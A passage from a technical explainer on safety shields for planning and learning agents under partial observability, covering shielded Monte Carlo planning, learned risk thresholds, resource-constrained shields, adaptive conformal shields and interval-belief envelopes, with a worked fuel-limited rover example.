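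An agent may still need a model after the shield is removed. If its network takes the support as an input, as in the comparison of rewards after the switch, the agent has to keep tracking the support on the graph.

### Shielding a planner that simulates the future

An agent can plan each action when it needs one instead of learning a policy in advance. Partially observable Monte Carlo planning (POMCP) is a widely used algorithm for this. It represents the belief as a collection of sampled states, called particles, and uses a simulator to try out possible futures.

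Each simulation starts from a randomly chosen particle. POMCP records the results in a tree that branches on actions and observations. At a history $h$ that is already in the tree, the simulation takes the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$V(ha) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\log N(h)}{N(ha)}}.$$

Here $V(ha)$ is the average return of the simulations that took $a$ after $h$, $N$ counts visits, and $c$ sets how much the planner favours actions it has rarely tried. After thousands of simulations, the agent takes the action with the highest average return at the tree's root, which represents its current situation. It then observes the result and plans again.

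This procedure does not rule out unsafe actions. Sheng and colleagues describe a robot that crosses a six-by-six grid and overshoots by one cell with probability 0.2. The reward is −1 for each step, −5 for hitting an obstacle, and 1,000 for reaching the goal. With these rewards, a planner may risk a collision to save a few steps. The researchers used winning regions to shield POMCP in two ways.

Pruning at the root removes unsafe actions before the search begins. Suppose the robot may be in the second or third cell of the top row, and the fifth cell contains an obstacle. A move east could take it to the third, fourth or fifth cell, so the shield removes "east". The check is simple, but it covers only the next action. The robot can still drive through obstacles later in a simulation, so the planner may choose a route because of a shortcut that the shield will block when the robot reaches it.

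Backtracking applies the check throughout the search. Whenever a simulated action produces a set of particles outside the winning region, the planner removes that action at that point in the tree. It can then estimate returns from futures the shield would permit.

The table shows averages over ten runs for five of the nine instances that Sheng and colleagues tested. The shielded returns are for factored shields, which they compute separately for each part of a model.

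| Instance | Unsafe visits, no shield | Return, no shield | Return, pruning at the root | Return, backtracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle, 9×9 grid | 1.9 | 974 | 939 | 964 |
| Refuel, 9×9 grid | 40.0 | 742 | −260 | 761 |
| Refuel, 12×12 grid | 192.1 | −199 | −248 | 934 |
| Rocks, 8×8 grid | 0.5 | 1,013 | 407 | 1,092 |
| Rocks, 9×9 grid | 1.9 | 1,008 | −119 | 540 |

The shielded planners made no unsafe visits in any of the 300 runs across all instances and variants. The counts for the unshielded planners are of visits to unsafe states, not separate accidents. In the larger Refuel grid, the 192 visits probably come from a rover that emptied its 8-unit battery early and then stood still, with every further step counting as another visit.

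Backtracking usually gave higher returns than pruning at the root, and much higher returns in Refuel and Rocks. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1,000, so a negative return means that the robot seldom reached it. The guarantee of reaching the goal holds only for fair policies. A planner that always takes the action with the highest estimate may not be fair, and poor estimates can keep it away from the goal.

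Factored shields are useful mainly because they can be computed for larger models. In the six instances that also had a whole-model shield, neither kind consistently gave higher returns. With backtracking, the return in the 9×9 Refuel grid was 905 with the whole-model shield and 761 with the factored one, but in the smallest Rocks instance it was 1,021 with the whole-model shield and 1,062 with the factored one.

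Every shielded planner took less than 1.5 seconds per step, and Sheng and colleagues call the effect on planning time negligible. The effect was small in absolute terms, but the relative change varied. Backtracking with the whole-model shield raised the time from 0.13 to 0.32 seconds in the 9×9 Obstacle grid, but cut it from 0.84 to 0.53 seconds in the smallest Refuel grid, where pruning left fewer branches to search.

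### When the particles miss a possible state

A support shield is safe because the support contains every possible state, but a collection of particles may miss some. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that pruning at the root can therefore overlook unsafe states, and they rely on having enough particles. Backtracking has the same weakness, although they don't repeat the warning when they argue that it is safe. Because every subset of a winning support is also winning, missing states can only make the shield more permissive.

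Their planner started with 10,000 particles. A state with 1% probability is almost certain to appear among them, but a one-in-a-million state will be missing about 99% of the time. The shield therefore loses its guarantee for the rare outcomes that distinguish it from a shield based on probabilities. A designer can avoid this by tracking the exact support on the graph, as in the loop for learners, and using the particles only to estimate returns.

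### Learning rules from the planner's own behaviour

Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli (2023), in *Risk-aware shielding of Partially Observable Monte Carlo Planning policies*, shield POMCP with an expert's rule rather than a computed winning region. The expert leaves a threshold in the rule unknown, as in "recharge if the chance of reaching the next station is below $u$". The researchers record the planner's beliefs and actions, and a solver finds the threshold that fits as many of the recorded decisions as possible while meeting any requirements the expert adds. Because the rule need not fit every decision, the method can extract a useful rule from a planner that sometimes makes mistakes.

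One of their tests closely resembles the rover without a gauge. A robot with a 10-unit battery follows a path of 35 segments, and each segment uses one unit with probability 0.8. The robot gets only noisy readings of its charge. If the next station is three segments away and $b_i$ is the probability that $i$ units are left, its chance of getting there is

$$0.04\,b_1 + 0.36\,b_2 + \sum_{i=3}^{10} b_i.$$

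With 2 units, the robot succeeds if at least one of the first two segments uses no charge, which has probability $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$. With 1 unit, it succeeds only if neither segment uses any charge, which has probability $0.2^2 = 0.04$. With 3 or more, it always succeeds.

The solver set $u$ at about 0.99, so the robot may skip a recharge if its risk of stranding before the next station is about 1% or less. A support shield would require a recharge whenever the robot might have fewer than 3 units, however unlikely that was. The risk adds up over successive stretches, as it does with the look-ahead limits described earlier. A robot that took a 1% risk on each of ten stretches in a row would strand itself on about 10% of its trips.

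The shield applies the rules at the root of the search tree and does not restrict later simulated actions. It also permits an action if the current belief is close enough to one that satisfies the rule. If no action remains, the agent takes a safe default action chosen by the expert.

The expert's requirements may not limit the risk in every belief. In another test, a robot chooses its speed on path segments that may be clear, lightly obstructed or heavily obstructed, and the expert limits the risk of collision to 5%. The learned rule permits high speed if the probability that the segment is clear is at least 0.910 or the probability that it is heavily obstructed is at most 0.011. If the robot's belief gives light obstruction probability 1, the second condition holds and the rule permits high speed, although the risk of collision is 11%. The solver checked the limit for one combination of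 the thresholds, which does not cover this belief.

Mazzi and colleagues tested the shields mainly on planners they had deliberately tuned badly. In the battery test, the shield raised the average return from 30.3 to 42.5 for the worst-tuned planner and from 46.8 to 48.8 for the well-tuned one. Without a shield, the worst-tuned planner stranded the robot in 11 of 100 runs. The paper doesn't report how often this happened with a shield, so the returns are only indirect evidence of safety. In a larger version of the Rocks problem, a shielded planner with 2,048 particles achieved about the same return as an unshielded one with 4,096, and took 2.4 seconds instead of 4.1.

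The trade-off between support shields and learned rules is clearest in a version of the tiger problem where no observation reveals for certain which door hides the tiger. A support shield would never let the agent open a door there, while the learned rules let it open one after enough consistent hints. With these rules, even a planner that averaged −4.2 without them achieved the best policy's return of 3.7, but an agent that follows them will occasionally open the door with the tiger behind it.

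## When the variable that decides safety is hidden

When the rover has no fuel gauge, its fuel level is a hidden safety-critical variable, so the shield has to rely on the bounds that can be inferred from the history. The tighter those bounds are, the more actions the shield can allow.

### Counting moves instead of reading a gauge

If every move burned exactly 1 unit, the rover could count its moves instead of reading the gauge. It leaves the station with 12 units, so after $k$ moves it has $12-k$ left.

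When a move can burn 1 or 2 units, the count gives only a range, from $12-2k$ to $12-k$. In the table, the rover takes the route 0-1-2-1-2-1.

| Moves since refuelling | Cell | Possible fuel | Fuel needed for "right" | Shield without a gauge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 to 11 | 6 | permits "right" |
| 2 | 2 | 8 to 10 | 8 | permits "right" |
| 3 | 1 | 6 to 9 | 6 | permits "right" |
| 4 | 2 | 4 to 8 | 8 | blocks "right" |
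| 5 | 1 | 2 to 7 | 6 | blocks "right" |

After the fifth move, the shield blocks "right" because the tank may hold as little as 2 units. It would permit the move if the rover had a visible gauge that read 6 or 7. If each move burns 2 units with probability 0.1, the gauge would read 6 or 7 about 92% of the time, but a support shield doesn't use probabilities. The rover has to drive home, where the station fills the tank and the support becomes the single level 12 again.

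The shield needs only the lower end of the range here, because extra fuel never makes a move unsafe. A move right from cell $x$ after $k$ earlier moves leaves at least $12-2(k+1)$ units, and the next cell requires $2(x+1)$. The shield therefore permits the move exactly when

$$k + x \le 4.$$

The table of belief supports has shrunk to a counter and an addition.

The rover still misses some rock samples because it has no gauge. With the same 0.1 probability, a rover that has driven straight to cell 3 and back to cell 2 has 8 units left on 66% of its trips, which is enough to visit cell 3 again. A rover with a gauge could make that second visit, but a rover without one has to assume that it has 4 units, so it always goes home.

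### What makes a hidden variable recoverable

If the fuel lies between $l$ and $u$ before a move, and a move burns between $c_{\min}$ and $c_{\max}$ units, the fuel afterwards lies in

$$[\,l - c_{\max},\; u - c_{\min}\,].$$

Each move widens the range by $c_{\max}-c_{\min}$, which is 0 for fixed consumption and 1 for the rover. Predictable change keeps uncertainty from growing but does not reduce existing uncertainty. Suppose the station's pump sometimes stops early and leaves the tank with 10 to 12 units. Even if every move burned exactly 1 unit, the tank would still have three possible levels throughout the rest of the trip.

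A known start matters for this reason. With burns of 1 or 2 units, the faulty pump would keep the rover out of cell 3, because the rover might arrive with 4 units when it needs 6.

Observations can narrow the range by ruling out values. Suppose the rover has a gauge that is accurate to within 1 unit, and it reads 7 after the fifth move. The reading allows 6 to 8 units and the count allows 2 to 7. Together they leave 6 or 7, so the shield permits "right".

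Some actions provide information or remove the need for it. A rover that could lower a dipstick into its tank would learn its exact fuel level. It would have to do this while every possible level still left it a safe way home, because measuring in cell 3 does not help if the tank holds only 2 units there. Driving to the station sets the fuel level to a known value without revealing how much the rover had before. Because the rover has to refuel within six moves, it never has more than six possible levels to consider.

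### Refuel without its warning signals

Scarbro and Mangal made Refuel a harder test by hiding from the agent whether it had crashed and whether it had any fuel left. Their version has a seven-by-seven grid, fuel levels from 0 to 6, and one extra state for failure, which makes 344 states. There are only 29 observations, and they are noisy, so a state can produce observations that usually come from other states.

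The change affects a support shield indirectly. While the agent obeys such a shield, its support contains no failure state, so a signal that it has not failed adds no information. The signal matters to an agent that has taken a risk. If, after the fifth move, the gaugeless rover ignored its shield and drove right, it would reach cell 2 with 0 to 6 units in its tank. A light showing that the tank was not empty would then rule out 0.

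The missing signals matter more while the shield is being built. A program that lists the reachable supports also follows unsafe actions, because the shield that would block them does not exist yet. Without the signals, a support that mixes crashed and intact agents no longer splits in two at the next observation, so it stays mixed and produces further mixed supports. Scarbro and Mangal report that the list became too long to complete, so they had no support shield to test on this version. Stopping at every support that contains a failure state would avoid some of this growth, but it is unclear how much, because the noise also increases the number of supports that contain no failure.

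### When the agent can read its resource level

*Shielding in Resource-Constrained Goal POMDPs* (Ajdarów, Brlej and Novotný, 2023) studies agents with a limited resource, such as battery charge, in a partially observable world. Unlike the rover without a gauge, these agents always see their resource level and can tell whether they are at a recharging station, but other parts of the state are hidden. In one test, an underwater vehicle gets noisy readings of its position. In another, an electric car crosses Manhattan without seeing whether traffic is low, medium or at its peak, although traffic affects how much charge each street will use.

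They justify the assumption by arguing that such an agent would normally have a sensor that measures its resource level. If the sensor's error has a known maximum, the agent can subtract that maximum from the reading and treat the result as its level.

The shield is much smaller when the level is visible, because it stores only the lowest level at which each action is safe for each belief support. For example, if a rover with a gauge could be in either cell 1 or cell 2, the entry for "left" would be 4 units. A larger tank adds no rows to this table, but it greatly increases the number of possible supports when the level is hidden.

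The shield of Ajdarów and colleagues also ensures that the agent can still reach a goal. The agent consumes a resource, so it must keep returning to recharging stations. Some stations may be traps, where it can recharge forever but can no longer be certain of reaching the goal. Their algorithm repeatedly finds such traps and stops counting them as stations. Once none remain, every station the agent relies on offers some chance of reaching the goal safely, so an agent that keeps returning is certain to reach it eventually.

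This approach handled the Manhattan model, which has 22,434 states, in 65 seconds. The model has exactly a third as many observations as states, as expected if only the three traffic conditions are hidden. In that case, each observation allows at most seven supports, so the large number of states adds little difficulty.

In the largest underwater test, a planner with the shield never ran out of charge, while the same planner without it ran out in 94% of runs. This comparison makes the shield look better than it is, because the unshielded planner ignored its resource level. In Manhattan, the unshielded planner ran out in only 1 of 100 runs and reached its destination in 56% of runs, compared with 50% for the shielded planner. Ajdarów and colleagues explain that the unshielded planner took a faster route with a small risk of running out.

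The rover without a gauge could use a shield of this kind by simulating a gauge that starts at 12 and drops by 2 with every move. The simulated reading would never be higher than the true level, so every permitted move would be safe, but the shield would be no more permissive than the counting rule.

### Parameters that stay fixed for an episode

Fuel changes with every move, so the rover has to keep estimating it. Other hidden variables, such as friction or the weight of a load, stay the same for a whole episode (one run of the task from start to finish), so evidence about them can accumulate.

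Suppose the rover's wheels slip with probability 0.1 on gravel and 0.4 on sand, and before the first move both kinds of ground are equally likely. After $n$ moves with $m$ slips, the odds in favour of gravel are

$$\left(\frac{0.1}{0.4}\right)^{m}\left(\frac{0.9}{0.6}\right)^{n-m}.$$

Each slip divides the odds of gravel over sand by 4, and each clean move multiplies them by 1.5. After 2 slips in 20 moves, the odds are about 92 to 1, or a 98.9% probability of gravel. Sand still stays in the support forever, because every sequence of slips and clean moves is possible on sand.

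Keeping both possibilities makes a support shield no more restrictive here, because a slip can happen on either kind of ground and the shield has to allow for one anyway. A hidden parameter affects the shield's decisions only if it changes which outcomes are possible. Suppose the alternative to sand were rock, on which the wheels never slip. A single slip would rule out rock, but no number of moves without a slip would rule out sand, the worse ground.

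Sometimes a single observation reveals the hidden variable, whichever value it has. Suppose every move burns exactly 1 unit of fuel on firm ground and exactly 2 on soft ground, and the station displays how much fuel it pumps. If the rover drives to cell 1 and back, the pump delivers 2 units if the ground is firm and 4 if it is soft. The ground stays the same for the rest of the episode, so if it is firm, the rover can from then on make 12 moves between refuellings instead of 6.

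A multi-environment MDP describes such problems. It is a finite set of MDPs with the same states and actions but different transition functions $T_1,\dots,T_n$. The agent sees the state, but not which of the environments it is in. This is a special POMDP whose only hidden part is the number of the environment. The belief support consists of the visible state and the set $J$ of environments that remain possible. When action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$, the agent keeps only the environments in which this can happen:

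$$J' = \{\, i \in J : T_i(s,a,s') > 0 \,\}.$$

The set $J$ can lose members but never regain them, which makes these models easier to handle than general POMDPs. For a rover with a gauge and three possible kinds of ground, there are at most $52 \times 7 = 364$ supports. An algorithm can start with the cases where only one environment is left, then handle pairs, then all three, because each set leads only to itself or to smaller sets.

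A shield for such a model may have to block more actions at first, and can allow more once an observation has ruled out the worst environment.

### Learning the physics during the episode

Friction and mass can take any value on a continuous scale, and the designer may not have an exact model for even one value. In *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025) propose a shield for this setting that learns how the robot moves while the robot is moving. The robot can observe its own position and the nearby obstacles, but not the friction and mass that affect how it responds to its controls.

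The prediction comes from a function encoder, a set of neural networks $g_1,\dots,g_k$ trained in advance on many versions of the environment. The predicted next state is a weighted sum of their outputs:

$$\hat{s}_{t+1} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} b_i\, g_i(s_t,a_t).$$

The networks stay fixed during the episode, and only the weights $b_i$ change. The program fits them by least squares to the robot's movements so far, which is fast because there are few weights. The policy also receives the weights as a summary of the current physics.

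If the robot is far enough from every obstacle, the shield does nothing. Otherwise it takes several candidate actions from the policy, predicts where each would lead and gives each a score,

$$\text{score} = \text{predicted safety margin} - 2L\,\Gamma_t.$$

The safety margin is the distance to the nearest obstacle minus the required minimum, $\Gamma_t$ is an allowance for prediction error, and $L$ is the most the margin can change per unit of error. The factor 2 allows for possible errors in the predictions for both the robot and the obstacles. With $L=1$ and a predicted margin of 0.10, an allowance of 0.03 gives a score of 0.04, so the action passes. With an allowance of 0.06, the score is −0.02 and the action fails. The shield picks at random among the highest-scoring actions that pass. If none passes, it takes the highest-scoring action, so the robot always has an action to take.

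The allowance comes from conformal prediction, which derives error limits from past errors. With 100 recorded errors and a target failure rate of 2%, the basic version uses the 99th smallest error as the limit. The shield uses an adaptive version that adjusts the limit as new errors arrive.

Kwon and colleagues prove a bound on the long-run share of steps that violate the safety condition. If predictions exceed the allowance with probability at most $\delta$, this share is at most

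$$\delta + \bar{\epsilon}\,(1-\delta),$$

where $\bar{\epsilon}$ is the share of steps at which no action passes the test. With $\delta = 0.02$ and $\bar{\epsilon} = 0.05$, the bound is 6.9%. Even if some action always passes, the bound still allows 20 violations in 1,000 steps. This is a much weaker promise than that of a support shield.

The theorem also does not determine $\bar{\epsilon}$. This shield typically checks only one or two steps ahead, unlike one built from a safe set, so it may let a robot accelerate towards an obstacle until no available action can avoid a collision.

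The assumption about prediction errors also deserves some caution. Ordinary conformal prediction requires exchangeable data, meaning roughly that the order of the data carries no information. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that a moving robot's data are not exchangeable, and they rely on the adaptive version to keep the error rate near its target. They also collect the first 100 steps of each episode without applying the error allowance, when the robot has the least data about its physics. These steps have almost no effect on a long-run average, but they would make up a tenth of a 1,000-step episode.

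The tests used two simulated robots and four tasks, and properties such as gravity, mass and friction changed between episodes. Kwon and colleagues combined the shield with a training method that discourages risky actions. Most of their comparisons of reward and safety favour the combination, even against learners that received the true parameters, but the effect varied by task. For a learner called PPO-Lag, the combination reduced the share of unsafe steps in one task from 13.4% to between 2.0% and 4.3%, depending on how many candidate actions the shield considered. In another task, the share went from 3.4% to between 3.4% and 3.8%. The share did not reach zero in any task.

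The number of candidates had no consistent effect on safety. Kwon and colleagues attribute this mainly to large prediction errors. Adding candidates makes it more likely that one of them is safe, but also that an unsafe one gets a high score by mistake.

### When the data cannot tell two values apart

More data does not always help. In the rover example, every move burns exactly 1 unit of fuel on firm ground or exactly 2 on soft ground. Without the display on the pump, the rover sees only its cell. As long as it refuels within six moves, its observations are the same on both kinds of ground. They would differ only if it stayed out longer, and on soft ground it would then run out of fuel. A shield that prevents stranding therefore also keeps the rover from ever learning which ground it is on.

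Two values $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ of a hidden variable are unidentifiable under a policy if every history is equally likely under both. Bayes' rule then multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, so that

$$\frac{\Pr(\theta_1 \mid h)}{\Pr(\theta_2 \mid h)} = \frac{\Pr(\theta_1)}{\Pr(\theta_2)}$$

for every history $h$. If the designer initially gave firm ground a probability of 99%, it will still be 99% after a million trips. The number may look like the result of long experience, but it is only the original guess.

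A guarantee may still be possible, because a shield only needs a policy that is safe for every value the hidden variable could still have. The rover can plan for 2 units per move, which is also safe on firm ground. The only drawback is that it collects fewer rock samples.

No such policy exists when the possible values require opposite actions, as on the two identical hilltops where one direction leads over a cliff. Ajdarów and colleagues give a similar example in which an agent reaches one of two states that look the same. The agent needs one action to move on from the first state and a different action to move on from the second, and a wrong choice can leave it at a station from which it cannot reach the goal.

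A less obvious problem arises when two values of the hidden variable would produce the same results for everything the agent has done so far but different results for its next action. Consider a wheeled robot on a floor that may be dry, with a friction coefficient of 0.6, or icy, with a coefficient of 0.1. If the robot never accelerates or brakes at more than 0.9 metres per second squared, its wheels grip equally well on both floors, so its driving doesn't reveal which floor it is on. But an emergency stop from 2 metres per second takes about 0.3 metres on the dry floor and 2 metres on the icy one.

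A learned model is particularly vulnerable here. If the current episode has included only gentle driving, the model's predictions will have been accurate and its error allowance will be small, but both may be badly wrong at the first emergency stop. Kwon and colleagues warn that their shield may fail when the data used to train the function encoder cover extreme physics poorly. The icy floor example shows that data from the current episode can also be too narrow.

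The robot can identify the surface from its stopping distance if it brakes early enough. A hard stop with 3 metres of clear floor ahead is safe on both surfaces. A support shield whose model includes both surfaces permits this test, but the policy has to choose to perform it.

### Why a network with memory carries no guarantee

A designer could train a recurrent network instead of tracking a support. The network keeps a set of internal numbers and updates them after every observation. It can learn to count moves and may estimate the fuel very well, but an accurate estimate is not enough to make the rover safe.

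Suppose the network always gives the exact average of the possible fuel levels, weighted by their probabilities. The rover then applies the rules for a visible gauge to this average. If moves burn 2 units with probability 0.1, the average after the route 0-1-2-1-2-1 is 6.5 units. "Right" requires 6, so the rover returns to cell 2 before it heads home. The whole trip takes eight moves, and the rover is stranded if at least five of them burn 2 units. This happens about once in 2,300 trips, even though the average is exact, because the average does not show how low the fuel might be.

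Testing may not reveal the problem, because there is a 65% chance that 1,000 trips along this route would all end safely. To show with 95% confidence that a policy strands the rover less than once in 10,000 trips, a designer would need about 30,000 test trips without a failure. The result would apply only to that policy under those conditions, so the designer would have to repeat the tests after retraining the network.

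In practice, networks also make mistakes of their own, and some can use only part of the history. The controller that Scarbro and Mangal trained for Refuel receives its last ten observations and actions. For the gaugeless rover, ten steps would be enough to include the last visit to the station, but three would not. The sequence "cell 1, cell 2, cell 1" can end after three moves, when "right" is safe, or after five, when it is not. Even when the input contains everything the network needs, training does not ensure that the network will use it correctly in every history, particularly histories that were rare or absent during training.

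Knowing the hidden variable does not guarantee safe behaviour either. Kwon and colleagues compared learners in environments with fixed physics and in ones where the physics changed between episodes. All the learners performed noticeably worse when the physics changed, even though they received the true changes as input. In a separate test of networks that infer the physics from history, a transformer gave less stable predictions than the function encoder. With the same shield, the transformer also led to lower rewards and more violations.

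A recurrent policy with a support shield can still use everything it has inferred to decide which rocks are worth visiting, while a separate counter tracks the lowest possible fuel level.

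## Using probabilities when support alone blocks too much

After the route 0-1-2-1-2-1, the rover without a gauge is in cell 1 with 2 to 7 units of fuel. "Right" requires 6 units, so the support shield sends it home. But if a move burns 2 units with probability 0.1, the worst case of 2 units has a probability of only 1 in 100,000. The rover has 6 or 7 units with probability

$$0.9^5 + 5 \cdot 0.1 \cdot 0.9^4 \approx 0.919.$$

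A shield can use this number instead of the list of possible fuel levels. Let $\Omega(s)$ be the set of actions that a shield for visible states permits in state $s$. Under a belief $b$, the probability that $\Omega$ permits action $a$ in the true state is

$$\phi_a(b) = \sum_{s \,:\, a \in \Omega(s)} b(s).$$

Scarbro and Mangal permit $a$ if this score is at least a chosen belief threshold $\beta$. With a threshold of 0.90 the rover may drive right, and with 0.95 it has to go home.

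### Why the threshold is not a limit on harm

At a score of 0.919, the risk of an accident is much smaller than 8.1%. With 5 units of fuel in cell 1, for example, $\Omega$ blocks "right" because the move may burn 2 units and leave the rover in cell 2 with 3 units, where it needs 4. Nine times out of ten, the move burns only 1 unit and the rover stays in the safe set. Over all possible fuel levels, the chance of leaving the safe set is about 1.6%.

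The rover usually gets home even from outside the safe set. If it turns back after this move, it completes the eight-move trip described earlier, which strands it in about one in 2,300 attempts.

The table compares this move with a second visit to cell 3 on the route 0-1-2-3-2-3, and with a left turn on one of the two look-alike hilltops when the belief gives hill A a probability of 0.919. The last column assumes that the rover then drives straight home.

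| Action | Score | Chance of leaving the safe set | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Right" in cell 1 after five moves | 0.919 | 1.6% | 0.04% |
| "Right" in cell 2 after four moves | 0.656 | 8.1% | 0.04% |
| "Left" on a hilltop | 0.919 | 8.1% | 8.1% |

The two fuel decisions carry the same risk of stranding because both trips take eight moves, but a threshold of 0.90 permits one and blocks the other. It also permits the turn on the hilltop, which is about 190 times as dangerous. The score measures only how likely the action is to be on the permitted list, not what happens if it isn't. A designer therefore cannot choose $\beta$ from an acceptable accident rate alone, because the choice also depends on how quickly a mistake leads to harm and whether the agent can recover from it.

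### Supports estimated from data

The rover's observations are simple enough for a designer to list which ones each state can produce. When a neural network produces the observations, the designer usually has to estimate this list from examples.

One of Scarbro and Mangal's environments is TaxiNet, in which a network uses camera images to estimate an aircraft's heading and its distance from the taxiway centreline. The model has 16 states and 16 observations, so it has 256 emission probabilities. Building a support shield requires knowing which of these are zero, and no finite set of images can show that.

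Suppose a designer has 300 labelled images of one state, and the network never produces a certain observation from them. The upper end of a 95% confidence interval for its probability is

$$1 - 0.025^{1/300} \approx 1.2\%.$$

If all 256 intervals must be correct at once with 95% confidence, each one needs a much smaller chance of error, and the bound rises to 3.0%. A million images of the state would bring the bound below one in 100,000, but not to zero.

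If the designer treats as possible every observation that the data cannot rule out, every state can produce every observation. Observations then remove no states from the support. The support grows with each uncertain move until it contains states that need opposite corrections. For example, if an aircraft might be at either edge of the taxiway, no turn is safe in both cases.

If the designer instead treats unseen observations as impossible, the support may stop including the true state, as in the example of the misread post. An error with a true rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of never appearing in 300 images. In operation, it would appear at least once in about 18% of runs that spend 20 steps in that state.

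A compromise would be to ignore only errors below some small rate, but this accepts a chance of being wrong, and a support shield cannot add up that chance over a run. Scarbro and Mangal make the related criticism that a support does not distinguish between a state with probability 0.49 and one with probability 0.0001. In a system with noisy perception, that distinction may determine whether any useful action remains.

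### An interval for every error rate

Using a belief avoids having to decide what is impossible, but the belief depends on emission probabilities that are estimates. Scarbro and Mangal therefore use an interval POMDP, in which the transition probabilities are exact and each emission probability $Z(o \mid s)$ may lie anywhere between a lower bound $Z^-(o \mid s)$ and an upper bound $Z^+(o \mid s)$, as long as the probabilities for each state add up to 1.

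The bounds are Clopper-Pearson intervals, which come directly from the binomial distribution. Suppose $k$ of the $n$ images of a state produced observation $o$. The upper bound is the probability $p$ at which $k$ or fewer such images would occur with probability $\alpha/2$, and the lower bound is the one at which $k$ or more would:

$$\Pr[\mathrm{Bin}(n, Z^+) \le k] = \tfrac{\alpha}{2}, \qquad \Pr[\mathrm{Bin}(n, Z^-) \ge k] = \tfrac{\alpha}{2}.$$

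If $k = 0$, the lower bound is 0, and if $k = n$, the upper bound is 1. For 30 misreadings in 300 images and $\alpha = 0.05$, the interval runs from about 7% to 14%. Scarbro and Mangal chose this method because its intervals contain the true value with probability at least $1 - \alpha$ for every sample size. Wilson intervals, a common alternative, are narrower but can contain the true value less often than that when samples are small.

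To cover all the entries at once, the method divides the allowed chance of error among them. With 256 entries and 95% confidence overall, each interval may miss the true value with a probability of about 0.0002, which widens the interval in the example to roughly 5% to 18%. The overall confidence holds even if the errors are related, but the intervals are then wider than necessary. Errors for the same state are always related, because an image counted under one observation cannot count under another.

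### All the beliefs that fit the history

With intervals, a history no longer determines a single belief. Each choice of emission probabilities within the intervals gives its own belief by Bayes' rule, and the shield has to consider all of them. If $\mathcal{B}_t$ is the set of beliefs that are consistent with the history at step $t$, the exact shield permits $a$ when

$$\inf_{b \in \mathcal{B}_t} \phi_a(b) \ge \beta.$$

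Scarbro and Mangal work through an abstract example with two states that never change. It fits the tiger problem, where an agent listens for hints before opening one of two doors. In state 1 the tiger is behind the right door, and in state 2 it is behind the left. The agent's belief in state 1 is between 0.4 and 0.6 when it hears a hint that the tiger is on the right.

The raw interval for this hint in state 1 is 0.65 to 0.95, but the interval for the opposite hint is 0.10 to 0.30. Since the two probabilities add up to 1, only values from 0.7 to 0.9 are possible. In state 2, the same reasoning narrows the interval from 0.10–0.50 to 0.2–0.4. If $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the probabilities of the hint in the two states, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of state 1 over state 2 by $w_1/w_2$. The new odds are lowest when the old belief in state 1 and $w_1$ are as small as possible and $w_2$ is as large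 as possible, and highest in the opposite case:

$$\frac{0.7}{0.4} \cdot \frac{0.4}{0.6} = \frac{7}{6}, \qquad \frac{0.9}{0.2} \cdot \frac{0.6}{0.4} = \frac{27}{4}.$$

The new belief in state 1 therefore lies between 7/13, or about 0.54, and 27/31, or about 0.87.

Opening the left door is safe only in state 1, so its worst-case score is 7/13. A threshold of 0.6 blocks it. A shield that used the midpoint of every interval would calculate a belief of 0.73 and permit it.

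Each hint to the right multiplies the lowest odds of state 1 by at least 0.7/0.4 = 1.75, so after six such hints in a row the lowest belief in state 1 is just above 0.95. A shield with a threshold of 0.95 then lets the agent open the left door, whereas a support shield would never let it open either door.

### Why the exact set becomes intractable

The extreme beliefs were easy to work out with two states. In general, the update has two steps. The first applies the transition model, which is linear, so a convex set of beliefs (one that contains every mixture of its members) stays convex. The second multiplies each state's probability by an uncertain emission probability and then divides by the total, and the resulting set of beliefs may not be convex.

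The worst case for an action lies at a corner of the set, where every uncertain number is at its lowest or highest value. With 16 states, a single observation can produce up to $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ combinations of lowest and highest emission probabilities for each corner of the previous set. A second observation can raise the number of combinations to more than four billion. Scarbro and Mangal conclude that an agent cannot track the exact set while operating.

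They also allow the emission probabilities to change from one step to the next, which makes the set larger. For example, an agent might hear one hint to the right and then one to the left. If the network's error rates are unknown but fixed, the lowest possible belief in state 1 is 0.20. If they may change between the hints, it is 0.13, because in the worst case the probability of a correct hint is 0.7 at the first step and 0.9 at the second.

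This makes the shield more cautious than necessary when the rates are constant, but its guarantee still holds if they drift within the intervals. This also lets the agent update its set of beliefs at each step without reprocessing the whole history.

### Bounding the beliefs with linear programs

The shield keeps a simpler set that is certain to contain the exact one. Scarbro and Mangal call this simpler set an envelope, and it consists of a lower and an upper bound on the probability of each state. After each observation, the shield computes each new bound by solving a linear program, an optimisation problem in which the objective and all the constraints are linear. With 16 states, each update requires solving 32 linear programs.

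Bayes' rule has to be made linear first. Let $y_s$ be the probability of state $s$ after the move but before the observation, and let $w_s$ be the uncertain emission probability. The product $u_s = y_s w_s$ is not linear. But if $y_s$ lies between $L$ and $U$, and $w_s$ lies between $w^-$ and $w^+$, the product always satisfies four linear inequalities:

$$\begin{aligned}
u_s &\ge w^- y_s + L w_s - L w^-, & u_s &\ge w^+ y_s + U w_s - U w^+, \\
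u_s &\le w^- y_s + U w_s - U w^-, & u_s &\le w^+ y_s + L w_s - L w^+.
\end{aligned}$$

The first inequality, for example, follows from multiplying out $(y_s - L)(w_s - w^-) \ge 0$. These inequalities, known as a McCormick envelope, replace the exact product. If $y_s$ is between 0.4 and 0.6 and $w_s$ is between 0.7 and 0.9, then at $y_s = 0.5$ and $w_s = 0.8$ the inequalities allow $u_s$ to be anything from 0.39 to 0.41, while the true product is 0.40.

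The other obstacle is the division by the total. The Charnes-Cooper transformation removes it by multiplying all the variables by a common factor $t$, chosen so that the scaled values of $u_s$ add up to 1. The program can then minimise or maximise a scaled value directly. In the worst case of the tiger example, $u_1 = 0.28$ and $u_2 = 0.24$, so $t = 1/0.52$ and the scaled values are 7/13 and 6/13. The transformation adds no further error.

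A final linear program finds each action's lowest score over the envelope, and the shield permits the action if this score is at least $\beta$. Since the envelope contains every belief in the exact set, this score is no higher than the lowest score over the exact set. The approximation therefore permits only actions that the exact shield would permit, though it may block some of those.

The envelope can be loose because it bounds each state's probability separately. One set of error rates may make state 2 likely and another may make state 3 likely, but no single set makes both likely. The separate bounds may still allow a belief in which both states are likely.

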